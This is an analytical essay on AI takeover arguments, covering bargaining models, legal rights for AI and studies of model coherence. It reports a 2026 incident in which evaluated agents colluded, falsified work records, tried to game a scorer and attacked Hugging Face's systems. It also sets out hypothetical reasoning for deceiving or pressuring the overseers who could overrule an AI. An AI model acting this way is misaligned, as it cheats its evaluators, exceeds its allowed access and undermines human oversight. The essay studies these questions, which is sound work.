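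### Taking control without harming many people

In these examples, taking control ruins human welfare, so an AI that cares enough about people has a reason not to do it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this reason may not apply, because an AI can remove people's ability to overrule it while leaving nearly all of them unharmed.

Clark argues that as long as people can revoke an AI's goal, there is some chance that they will, which lowers how fully the AI can expect to achieve it. The AI would therefore gain if people became less likely to intervene. Gallow's results don't undermine this argument, because Clark doesn't assume that goals are random. An AI that valued human welfare wouldn't kill everyone to remove the risk, but it might deceive or pressure the few people who could stop it, or make itself indispensable to them.

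Suppose 800 people can overrule an AI that serves 8 billion, and the AI's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. Completely ruining the lives of those 800 would reduce the total by only one ten-millionth. The total would still rise if freedom from interference let the AI improve everyone else's welfare by slightly more than that. Clark says explicitly that this requires the AI to add up welfare person by person, the harm to stay with the overseers, and the AI to see no value in oversight as a way of catching its own mistakes.

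The last condition matters most, because an AI that thinks it might be wrong has a reason to keep people who can correct it. Thorstad similarly argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, so an AI that cares about the outcome should take it seriously. Clark agrees that an AI uncertain about its objectives may prefer to defer to people, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational.

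Clark also concedes that the argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it isn't enough to predict what the AI will do. The AI has a reason to weaken human control, much as Thorstad has a reason to rob the bank, but it may have stronger reasons not to.

Clark's formal argument assumes complete preferences and the other conditions that make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. Clark points out that it therefore doesn't cover an AI with preferential gaps, which Thornley has proposed building into AI so that it won't resist shutdown. Turner's agents maximize reward, and Gallow and Tarsney also assume expected-utility maximizers. Defenders dropped the assumption of maximization when they restated the AI risk argument in terms of planning. Before they can use these results to support the restated version, they need to explain why a good planner would behave like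 a maximizer when it had a chance to take control.

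## Would such an AI refuse every lasting compromise with humans?

An AI that has a use for every resource within reach might still settle for some of them, because trying to take everything can fail. A *stable compromise* is a division of resources or control that both the AI and humans continue to prefer over conflict. One of the maximizer predictions is that no such division exists.

### What share would be enough?

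Suppose an AI can either accept a share *s* of all resources or fight for the whole. It has probability *p* of winning everything, and losing is worth nothing to it. If u(*s*) is the value it places on a share *s*, it accepts the offer when

u(*s*) ≥ *p* × u(1).

If twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, it accepts any share of at least *p*. If value grows with the square root of resources, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much, it accepts any share of at least *p*². This AI is risk-averse: it would be as happy with a guaranteed quarter of all resources as with an even chance of getting everything. A satiable AI might gain value steadily until it had 1% of all resources, and none after that. It would accept any share of at least 0.01*p*.

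| How the AI values resources | Smallest share it accepts with a 50% chance of winning | Smallest share it accepts with a 99% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 50% | 99% |
| By the square root of the amount | 25% | 98% |
| In proportion up to 1%, then no more | 0.5% | 0.99% |

If the AI has even odds of winning, risk aversion halves the share of resources humans must give up. But risk aversion makes almost no difference once the AI is nearly certain to win, because there is hardly any risk left to avoid. Even an AI that got only twice as much value from a thousand times the resources would then demand a share of about 90%.

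Satiation still helps, because an AI that wants only 1% of resources and already has it gains nothing by fighting, even if it is sure to win. But, as in the earlier takeover example, a weak desire for more digits of π can give it a reason to fight. Suppose owning everything would provide digits worth a tenth as much to the AI as achieving its main goal. If it has a 50% chance of winning, it will still settle for about half a percent of resources. If it has a 99% chance, it will demand 89%, because its main goal is almost certain to be met either way, so its choice depends mainly on how many digits it can get.

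### War, promises and time

War usually destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, which gives both a reason to settle. In an example from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), war would destroy 20% of resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both do better under any split that gives each more than 40%.

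If both sides value resources in proportion to the amount, the range of splits they would both accept is as wide as the share that war would destroy, whatever the odds of victory. In this example, war would destroy 20% of the resources, so an AI with a 99% chance of victory would accept as little as 79.2%, and humans would accept as little as 0.8%. Near-certain victory therefore doesn't rule out a deal, though it may leave humans with a bad one. The range nearly disappears if the AI can win without destroying much.

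The odds of winning a conflict may also change after the two sides agree. An AI with an even chance of winning might accept half of all resources today but want more once its chance rises to 99%. It could promise to respect the original division, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was strong enough to break it. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still might win, and an AI that foresees their attack has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap.

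A satiable AI avoids the trap because 1% satisfies it whatever the odds. But humans would have to know that it was satiable, and an AI that wanted everything would have a reason to pretend to be satiable.

### Do conflicting goals lead to destruction?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that powerful AI systems will probably come into conflict with humans, partly because people will build them to promote the welfare of some humans over others. They gave this as one reason to doubt that these systems' goals will keep humanity safe.

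Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replied that nation-states fit the same description. States make long-term plans, build armies in peacetime, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people. Anyone who predicted that states would destroy humanity would still have to explain how, perhaps by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the leaders who control them. Svarc thinks people who predict this of AI should give a similar explanation.

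Svarc also doesn't think instrumental convergence is enough to predict destruction. Like Thorstad, Svarc points out that power can be useful without being worth pursuing regardless of the consequences. The prediction would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power at humanity's expense is the AI's best option, all things considered. Svarc calls this claim Instrumental Power Risk and finds it much less plausible than instrumental convergence.

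Cappelen and colleagues sympathized with both points, and answered that they had only meant to lower the estimated probability that alignment succeeds. But they saw an important difference between AI and states. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage that others could do. This kind of deterrence requires roughly comparable power, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

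This is a good reason not to rely on threats, but it doesn't show that the AI would attack. When the weaker side can't deter the stronger one, its safety depends on what the stronger side wants. France could overrun Luxembourg today but has no wish to, whereas Germany did overrun it in 1914 and again in 1940.

Cappelen and colleagues also pointed out that they were considering a period of thousands of years, over which states too might well cause human extinction. The long period makes a lasting compromise harder to achieve. A compromise with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year would more likely than not collapse within about 700 years.

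Their other reply was that a desire for self-preservation or power is more likely to end in catastrophe if people keep deleting AI systems, replacing them with better models and taking what they produce. Peace would then be worth little to the AI, so even a risky attack would be attractive.

### Could legal rights make peace last?

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop this last point into a proposal. Under current law, an AI is property, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it for any reason. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's should expect this to happen. Threatening to punish it for bad behaviour won't help much, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

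Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A law against deleting AI systems wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Humans would lose something every time they obeyed it, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would. The result also depends heavily on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack had a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but no protection of this kind could get them out of it. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them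 with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

A peace treaty fails for a simpler reason, which is that no court would be left to hear the case after a takeover.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it. A court can enforce an agreement to exchange computing time for a vaccine, though not a promise not to conquer the world. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack. As long as both sides expect to keep trading, neither has a reason to attack.

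The calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If an AI discounts any faster, no number of trades is enough. The same is true if the chance that trade will end for good is more than 0.06% per round.

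The model also leaves out any gains made after an attack, although an AI that won could go on producing things for itself. Peace is a stable outcome, but so is mutual attack, because each side's best response to an expected attack is to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and hope that legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who could still gain from one another, so they are relevant to AI only while humans have something to offer it.

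Salib and Goldstein argue that this could be true even if AI became better than humans at everything. Suppose a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage.

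In the same way, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. It could do the maintenance better itself, but that would take computing power away from finding primes. Paying people makes sense only if the AI is short of something people don't need, such as specialized chips. Salib and Goldstein say that if it is short of energy, it would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

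Their proposal applies to moderately powerful AI, which is strong enough to threaten humanity but could lose a war or suffer badly in one. If the AI is far stronger, they think rights make no difference: "We are dead either way." They also accept that property rights could help a moderately powerful AI become an overwhelmingly powerful one. To prevent this, they would forbid AI to improve itself without human oversight and require it to disclose how it uses its computing power.

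They also suggest that humans prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. This could deter even an AI that was certain to win. If winning meant losing a fifth of everything it valued, and it valued resources in proportion to their amount, the AI would accept a deal that left it with 80%. But it would be difficult to build a system that a much more capable AI couldn't disable before attacking.

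### Would a superintelligence leave humans a little sunlight?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that the size of the solar system gives a superintelligence no reason to spare the Earth. He is replying to the many people who are reassured by the thought that it could take almost everything else and leave the Earth alone. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger, but he won't do it just because he can afford it. Similarly, the AI would have to want to spare the Earth.

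Yudkowsky also denies that humans could buy the sunlight through trade. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain by trading instead of working separately, but not that trading with someone is better than taking what they have. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many owners their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but took their land instead.

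In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and turn the material into better trading partners. He says that horses lost their economic use, and that the ones still around are there because some people like them.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of this reasoning. They agree that trade stops protecting people once keeping them alive uses something the AI needs more. They are more optimistic because they mostly consider an AI that is short of chips, while Yudkowsky considers one that can use all the energy it can get.

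The compromise condition gives humans one more hope. If leaving sunlight for the Earth would take only one part in two billion of the AI's resources, even an AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity should prefer that to a war with more than a one-in-two-billion chance of losing everything. But Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, estimated that even a moderately advanced AI civilization could reduce its chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

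Soares thinks the AI would have a reason to go further, because humans who built one superintelligence might build a rival. Another reader replied that the AI could prevent this by assigning several AI guards to every person, which would take a trivial share of its resources. Either way, humans would have no threat left to bargain with.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano disagreed with Soares about what an AI with this much power would do. He guessed that killing humans would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Keeping the Earth habitable while industry expanded might delay the AI by about a month. Because the AI would gain so little by killing humans, he argued, even a very weak preference about whether they live would determine what it did.

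A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that people willingly spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and knew of no plausible argument for being confident that it wouldn't care about humans at all. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and thought Soares hadn't explained why it should be 99%, or even why it should be higher than 1%.

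Even an AI with an insatiable goal could be restrained by slight concern for humans. If sparing them takes a billionth of all resources, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would do so as long as it valued their survival more than a billionth as much as everything else. The earlier AI that wanted digits of π needed far more concern for people, because cooperating meant giving up nearly all its potential resources, whereas this AI has already taken control and would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

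But a gift of this kind isn't a compromise, because humans couldn't object if the AI changed its mind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a gift as a likely outcome, in which AI that cares slightly about human welfare lets people live, perhaps very comfortably, on a tiny share of the available resources, and humanity never regains control. That should somewhat reassure anyone who fears extinction, but not anyone who fears losing control.

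Soares replied that his post was about an AI completely indifferent to humans, and that he had not argued there that AI would be indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to replace humans with a version it preferred.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to make some changes. If it had a slight preference for free people getting what they want, it might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or it might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that having some human values is different from having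 all of them at a low weight.

This is a strong objection to expecting a good life under such an AI, but a weaker one to expecting survival, since people stay alive in several of their examples. Both sides are guessing about the psychology of minds that don't exist yet. Christiano's guess requires only that the AI have some preference for keeping actual people alive, but he also recognized that its preferences might count against them. For example, it might dislike humans or want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

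### Several AIs with different aims

Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely cause would be a war between AIs. Expanding a few days sooner brings almost no benefit to AI as a whole, but it could decide who wins a war between two AIs, so an AI at war might seize resources that humans need to survive.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility. Suppose a superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humans have a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned. If they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones might secure about 30% of resources, enough for humans to survive. A risk-averse person would prefer this to a 30% chance of getting all the resources.

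Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail. The AIs might fight, and the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present. Making an AI safe might also make it less capable, which would weaken its bargaining position. The model also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. But if developers all use the same flawed methods, the AIs may all turn out misaligned, and could reach a lasting compromise with each other that leaves humans out.

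### Who needs a maximizer?

Yudkowsky offers two technical reasons, both involving expected utility, to expect that some AI would want all the sunlight. An AI satisfied with a good enough outcome might build a maximizer to work for it, since doing so would also be good enough. And if training produced a utility function with a hundred parts, at least one part would probably always benefit from more energy.

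He asks readers not to rely on these reasons and gives a simpler one based on competition. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Similarly, people who retire after earning a million dollars don't prevent Elon Musk from existing. His argument would still apply if most AIs were easily satisfied, as long as one ambitious AI eventually gained enough power.

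Assuming the AI is a maximizer matters most when it could still lose. The prediction that an AI with a 99% chance of winning would demand nearly everything depends on it having at least one strong desire that more resources keep satisfying. Even a maximizer would accept any enforceable compromise worth more to it than fighting. The difficulty would be finding one that humans could also accept and that both sides could trust as the odds changed.

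An AI with overwhelming power could be dangerous without maximizing anything, as the settlers who took Native American land were. It would be dangerous if it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing, didn't care about them, and either had some use for what they need or destroyed it as a side effect. Skill at planning might help an AI gain that much power, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive when an AI is that powerful. But indifference to humans is a separate assumption about the AI's values.

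Those who hope for a settlement also rely on assumptions about how the AI makes decisions. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if the AI compares the long-run value of trade with the value of an attack, and acts on the result. An AI with conflicting or changeable goals might be less inclined to seize everything, but it might also break an agreement that benefits it.

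## Which picture fits the AI systems tested so far?

Arguments about what a good planner would want can't settle what existing AI systems are like. Grace suggested a way to check in her 2022 essay, where she followed many of her objections with a sketch of how the world might look if the objection were right.

In these sketches, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They make strategic plans and forecast business conditions, but they show no desire to optimize the universe and rarely do anything shocking. Most have near-term goals, so they have no reason to make large, long-term schemes. Nobody sees an incoherent AI make itself more coherent, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly.

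Grace also imagined that customers would mostly want systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. Companies now compete to build agents. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, quotes an OpenAI job advertisement that describes its agents as "persistent, proactive intelligence" able to operate computers and work with other agents. Jenner and Treutlein had expected companies to build agents, because people want objectives achieved. But as Breunig stresses, the developers cultivated these abilities deliberately, so the abilities don't show that training creates agents nobody asked for.

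### Do preferences become more consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models of different sizes which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

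The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three events, compared with the 25% expected from a model that chose at random. Larger models' answers also fitted a single utility scale better, and the value they gave a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

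Larger models give answers more like those of an expected-utility maximizer. This is some evidence for the older argument, because it is a fact about training, and Shah had said that the case for AI with goals must rest on facts about builders and training.

The test is limited, though, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". A model with a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have had to pick one. The models also didn't have to give anything up for the outcomes they chose, and a person can rank 500 outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but do very little about most of them.

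Mazeika and colleagues compared separate models and found that the larger ones had more consistent preferences. They did not observe any model making its own preferences more consistent, so their study doesn't contradict Grace's sign about incoherent AI. Someone who fears a consistent AI may not care, though, whether it made itself consistent or its developers did.

The content of the preferences partly supports each side. Larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give AI coercive power, the opposite of what the maximizer predictions suggest. But they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist retraining. The researchers also found values that nobody is likely to have chosen. GPT-4o's answers, for instance, implied that it would trade about ten American lives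 for one Japanese life. This supports the claim that developers can't reliably set an AI's goals, whatever it implies about takeover.

### Do failures point in one direction?

If an AI consistently pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether AI failures come from wrong aims or from incoherence. They divided error into two parts:

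error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a clock is always ten minutes fast. Its average squared error is 100, all from bias. A second clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. A third clock is 14 minutes fast half the time and 2 minutes slow the other half. It is 6 minutes fast on average, so its bias² is 36, and its variance is 64. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 64% for the third clock.

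Hägele and colleagues gave several models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but their errors were less consistent, so harder questions taking longer don't fully explain the pattern.

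Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With increasing size, the models improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

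Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion challenges the expectation that more capable systems will be more single-minded. It also fits the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models are psychologically complex.

However, error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a clockmaker reduces the third clock's bias² from 36 to 4 and its variance from 64 to 16, its error falls from 100 to 20, but its error-incoherence rises from 64% to 80%. Better engineering may also reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced it, but they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

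A more basic problem is that they studied models failing at tasks, while the restated argument is about AI that succeeds at very hard ones. A model that strays from its task during a long project doesn't yet satisfy the planning premise for projects of that length. Soares would say it lacks the wanting along with the skill.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. They warn that if developers train an AI towards a badly specified target, consistent error could come to dominate. More capable models would get closer to that target, but the target would still differ from what people wanted.

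The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's stated preferences fit on one scale. Hägele and colleagues measured whether its errors on repeated attempts at a task go in the same direction. A model could have preferences that fit on one scale and still make different mistakes on each attempt, or have circular preferences and make the same mistake every time. The fixed-goal claim is about whether an AI keeps an aim of its own from one long task to another, and neither study followed an AI to check this.

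### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of computer security exercises. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some exercises were impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the flag.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some that had been given impossible exercises found a way to message one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging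 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and some attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

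METR examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because METR used AI to classify the motives and had no time to check the results carefully.

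### Was this a drive for power?

Many people who fear catastrophe saw the incident as confirmation. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. When LessWrong's editors featured the report on their forum, one of them stressed that the agents had reasoned backwards from a goal as mundane as passing a test.

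They have a good case on instrumental convergence. Thorstad argued that the usefulness of power doesn't show that intelligent agents will pursue it. These agents did pursue credentials, computing resources and access to another company's servers, because they thought such things might help. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack took part in it. This doesn't fit Grace's picture of AI that rarely does anything shocking, or her suggestion that agents with near-term goals would have no incentive for large schemes.

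The goal was also satiable, since an agent can't do better than pass. But an agent with an impossible exercise can't succeed by honest work, whereas the AI that wanted to cure a disease could probably succeed by cooperating, so it had little to gain from a takeover. For an agent with an impossible exercise, any cheat that might succeed is an improvement, unless the agent cares enough about the rules it would be breaking. Most of these agents didn't, although METR found that they often recognized the attack as out of bounds. One justified continuing partly with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

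The agents had scruples but applied them unevenly. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, even though it had found the credentials that started the attack. None of the agents METR studied tried to alert a human.

There is much less evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake or without limit. One of the leading coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercises, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have stopped running. The agents worked hard to falsify records that the scorer might read, but rarely seemed concerned with deceiving people. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten agreed with a description of the incident as a textbook case of AI pursuing "task-success-based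 goals" in unintended ways, which fits the evidence better than a general desire for control.

Self-preservation explains the agents' behaviour poorly too. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Some set up scripts that would report to the board only after their own run had ended. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do either.

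But this generosity should also trouble critics of the fixed-goal claim. An agent that works for a result it will never see has a preference that extends beyond its current task. The agent that started the message board even gave its research to a newcomer that had the same exercise and more time. Nobody had assigned these agents to help one another. If the same concern for other agents appeared in unrelated work, it would begin to look like a goal that persists from task to task. METR couldn't investigate this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

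The incident also shows what Hägele and colleagues meant by consistent error. Hundreds of agents made the same mistake of trying to satisfy the scorer instead of using the particular flaw the exercise called for. They were a minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but the failure was far from random.

Cotra, one of the investigators, earlier told the story of Alex, an AI that takes over to secure more reward. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had expected to find agents stealing answers, but found them trying to undermine the scoring process. That behavior is closer to Alex's than critics might have expected. But it doesn't close the gap that Violet Hour pointed out, because an agent can care intensely about its score on the current task and have no use for power afterwards.

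Cotra nevertheless judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She agreed that the agents weren't following a long-term plan, but thought they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators. A reader of Redwood Research's blog accepted that an AI with one narrow objective can do severe harm without a hidden long-term plan, but thought the step from this incident to eventual takeover needed more evidence. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and doubts that the instrumental convergence thesis was ever clear enough to predict anything in particular.

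The most useful evidence would be what the agents did with their access after passing the test, when an agent with a narrow goal should have had no further use for it. Nobody observed this, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped abruptly early on July 12. Something outside their control probably ended their runs. OpenAI reports that agents went on compromising its own systems after July 13, but METR's investigation didn't cover that period.

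### Can systems that couldn't win tell us anything?

Defenders have a general reason to discount reassuring results. An AI with no chance of defeating humanity has little reason to try, whatever it wants. Even the AI that wanted digits of π would cooperate if its chance of winning were low enough. Grace herself said that "present systems aren't the concern".

The force of this objection depends on how likely the evidence would be on each view. By Bayes' theorem,

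new odds = old odds × P(*E* | *D*) / P(*E* | not *D*),

where *D* is the claim that an AI of some kind would seize control if it could, and *E* is what people observe. Suppose *E* is that a weak version of the AI makes no attempt. If *D* is false, this is certain. If *D* is true, it may still have a probability of 0.98, because the attempt would be hopeless. Someone who began with even odds should then lower their credence in *D* only from 50% to about 49.5%.

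So a well-behaved chatbot is weak evidence against catastrophe. But the same reasoning limits what defenders can conclude from the Hugging Face incident. The patient deceiver in Hubinger's story would avoid doing anything that might lead its developers to retrain it or switch it off. These agents left tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity. Such behaviour is much more likely from agents pursuing a passing grade than from patient deceivers. It is evidence about what training produces, and present systems can provide such evidence even though none of them could have won.

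The objection also assumes that an AI would recognize a hopeless attempt. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training might give models a tendency to seek power whether or not it serves a plan. Such a model could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a larger plan could work, so it might attempt a takeover that was bound to fail. If Taylor is right, a drive for power could become visible before any AI was strong enough to succeed, and a long absence of failed attempts would be stronger evidence than it is in the calculation above.

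The evidence has made some people more worried about AI. The economist Joshua Gans, long an optimist, had argued that society should wait for signs of real harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that METR's findings are such a sign and that he is now obliged to change his mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that predictions of doom can't be falsified, which raises the question of what evidence would move a committed defender of those predictions as far towards optimism.

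Critics should lose confidence if an agent kept gathering access its task didn't need after completing the task, or if the same unrequested aim kept appearing in unrelated tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' answers expressed a dislike of having their preferences changed. Critics should also worry if models began to act on that dislike, for example by interfering with their own retraining.

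Defenders should lose confidence if agents held wide access for months, had good opportunities to keep it secretly, and gave it up whenever a job ended. They could reply that the agents were waiting for better odds. Researchers could test that reply by placing agents in simulations where a grab for control has a 1%, 50% or 99% chance of success. If attempts became more common as the chance rose, good behaviour in weak systems would offer little reassurance about stronger ones. If agents declined even at 99%, waiting would no longer be a plausible explanation, provided that they couldn't tell the simulation from reality. Researchers will find that condition harder to meet as agents become more capable.

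## Can the weaker premises justify a high probability of catastrophe?

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligent AI would behave, so anyone who considers catastrophe nearly certain has to rely mostly on argument. The most confident statement of that argument is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Soares repeated both conditions when asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. The thesis therefore leaves open the possibility that better methods might work, but it implies that survival without them is very unlikely.

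### From success to wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to explain what they mean by wanting. Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and usually wins, and they call this wanting to win, whether or not the program feels anything. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their general principle: "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want." The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* defines wanting much as Soares did in 2023, so Christiano's objection still applies. An AI that pursues whatever goal it is given in the latest prompt also fits the definition.

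Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they can't predict its future behaviour from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to evolution, which favoured humans who had surviving children, yet humans ended up craving ice cream. They add that a world full of flourishing people is almost never the most efficient way to achieve a strange purpose. On the supplement page *Instrumental Convergence*, they write that a superintelligence would want to survive and to "claim all of the stars as resources". They therefore predict that an AI trained to succeed would behave like a maximizer.

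Finally, they think humans would lose any conflict, much as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would lose to a modern army.

Many details of this story are uncertain, but Yudkowsky thinks endpoints are easier to predict than the steps along the way. An amateur who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict the result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) similarly presents loss of control as the one "easy call" about a technology whose future is otherwise hard to imagine. The amateur's prediction is safe because everyone knows the champion is trying to win, but people disagree about what an AI would be trying to do.

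The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds the same gap. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity, and compares human plans to contain one to a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream. But the reviewer says the book relies throughout on two premises it barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

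The premise about long-term goals is close to the fixed-goal claim. The reviewer doesn't call the premise false, and points out that companies are trying to build AI employees that act independently. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It grants that an AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

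Critics have also attacked the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check its progress, or introduced clever tests. Barnett and colleagues add that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Training changes every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

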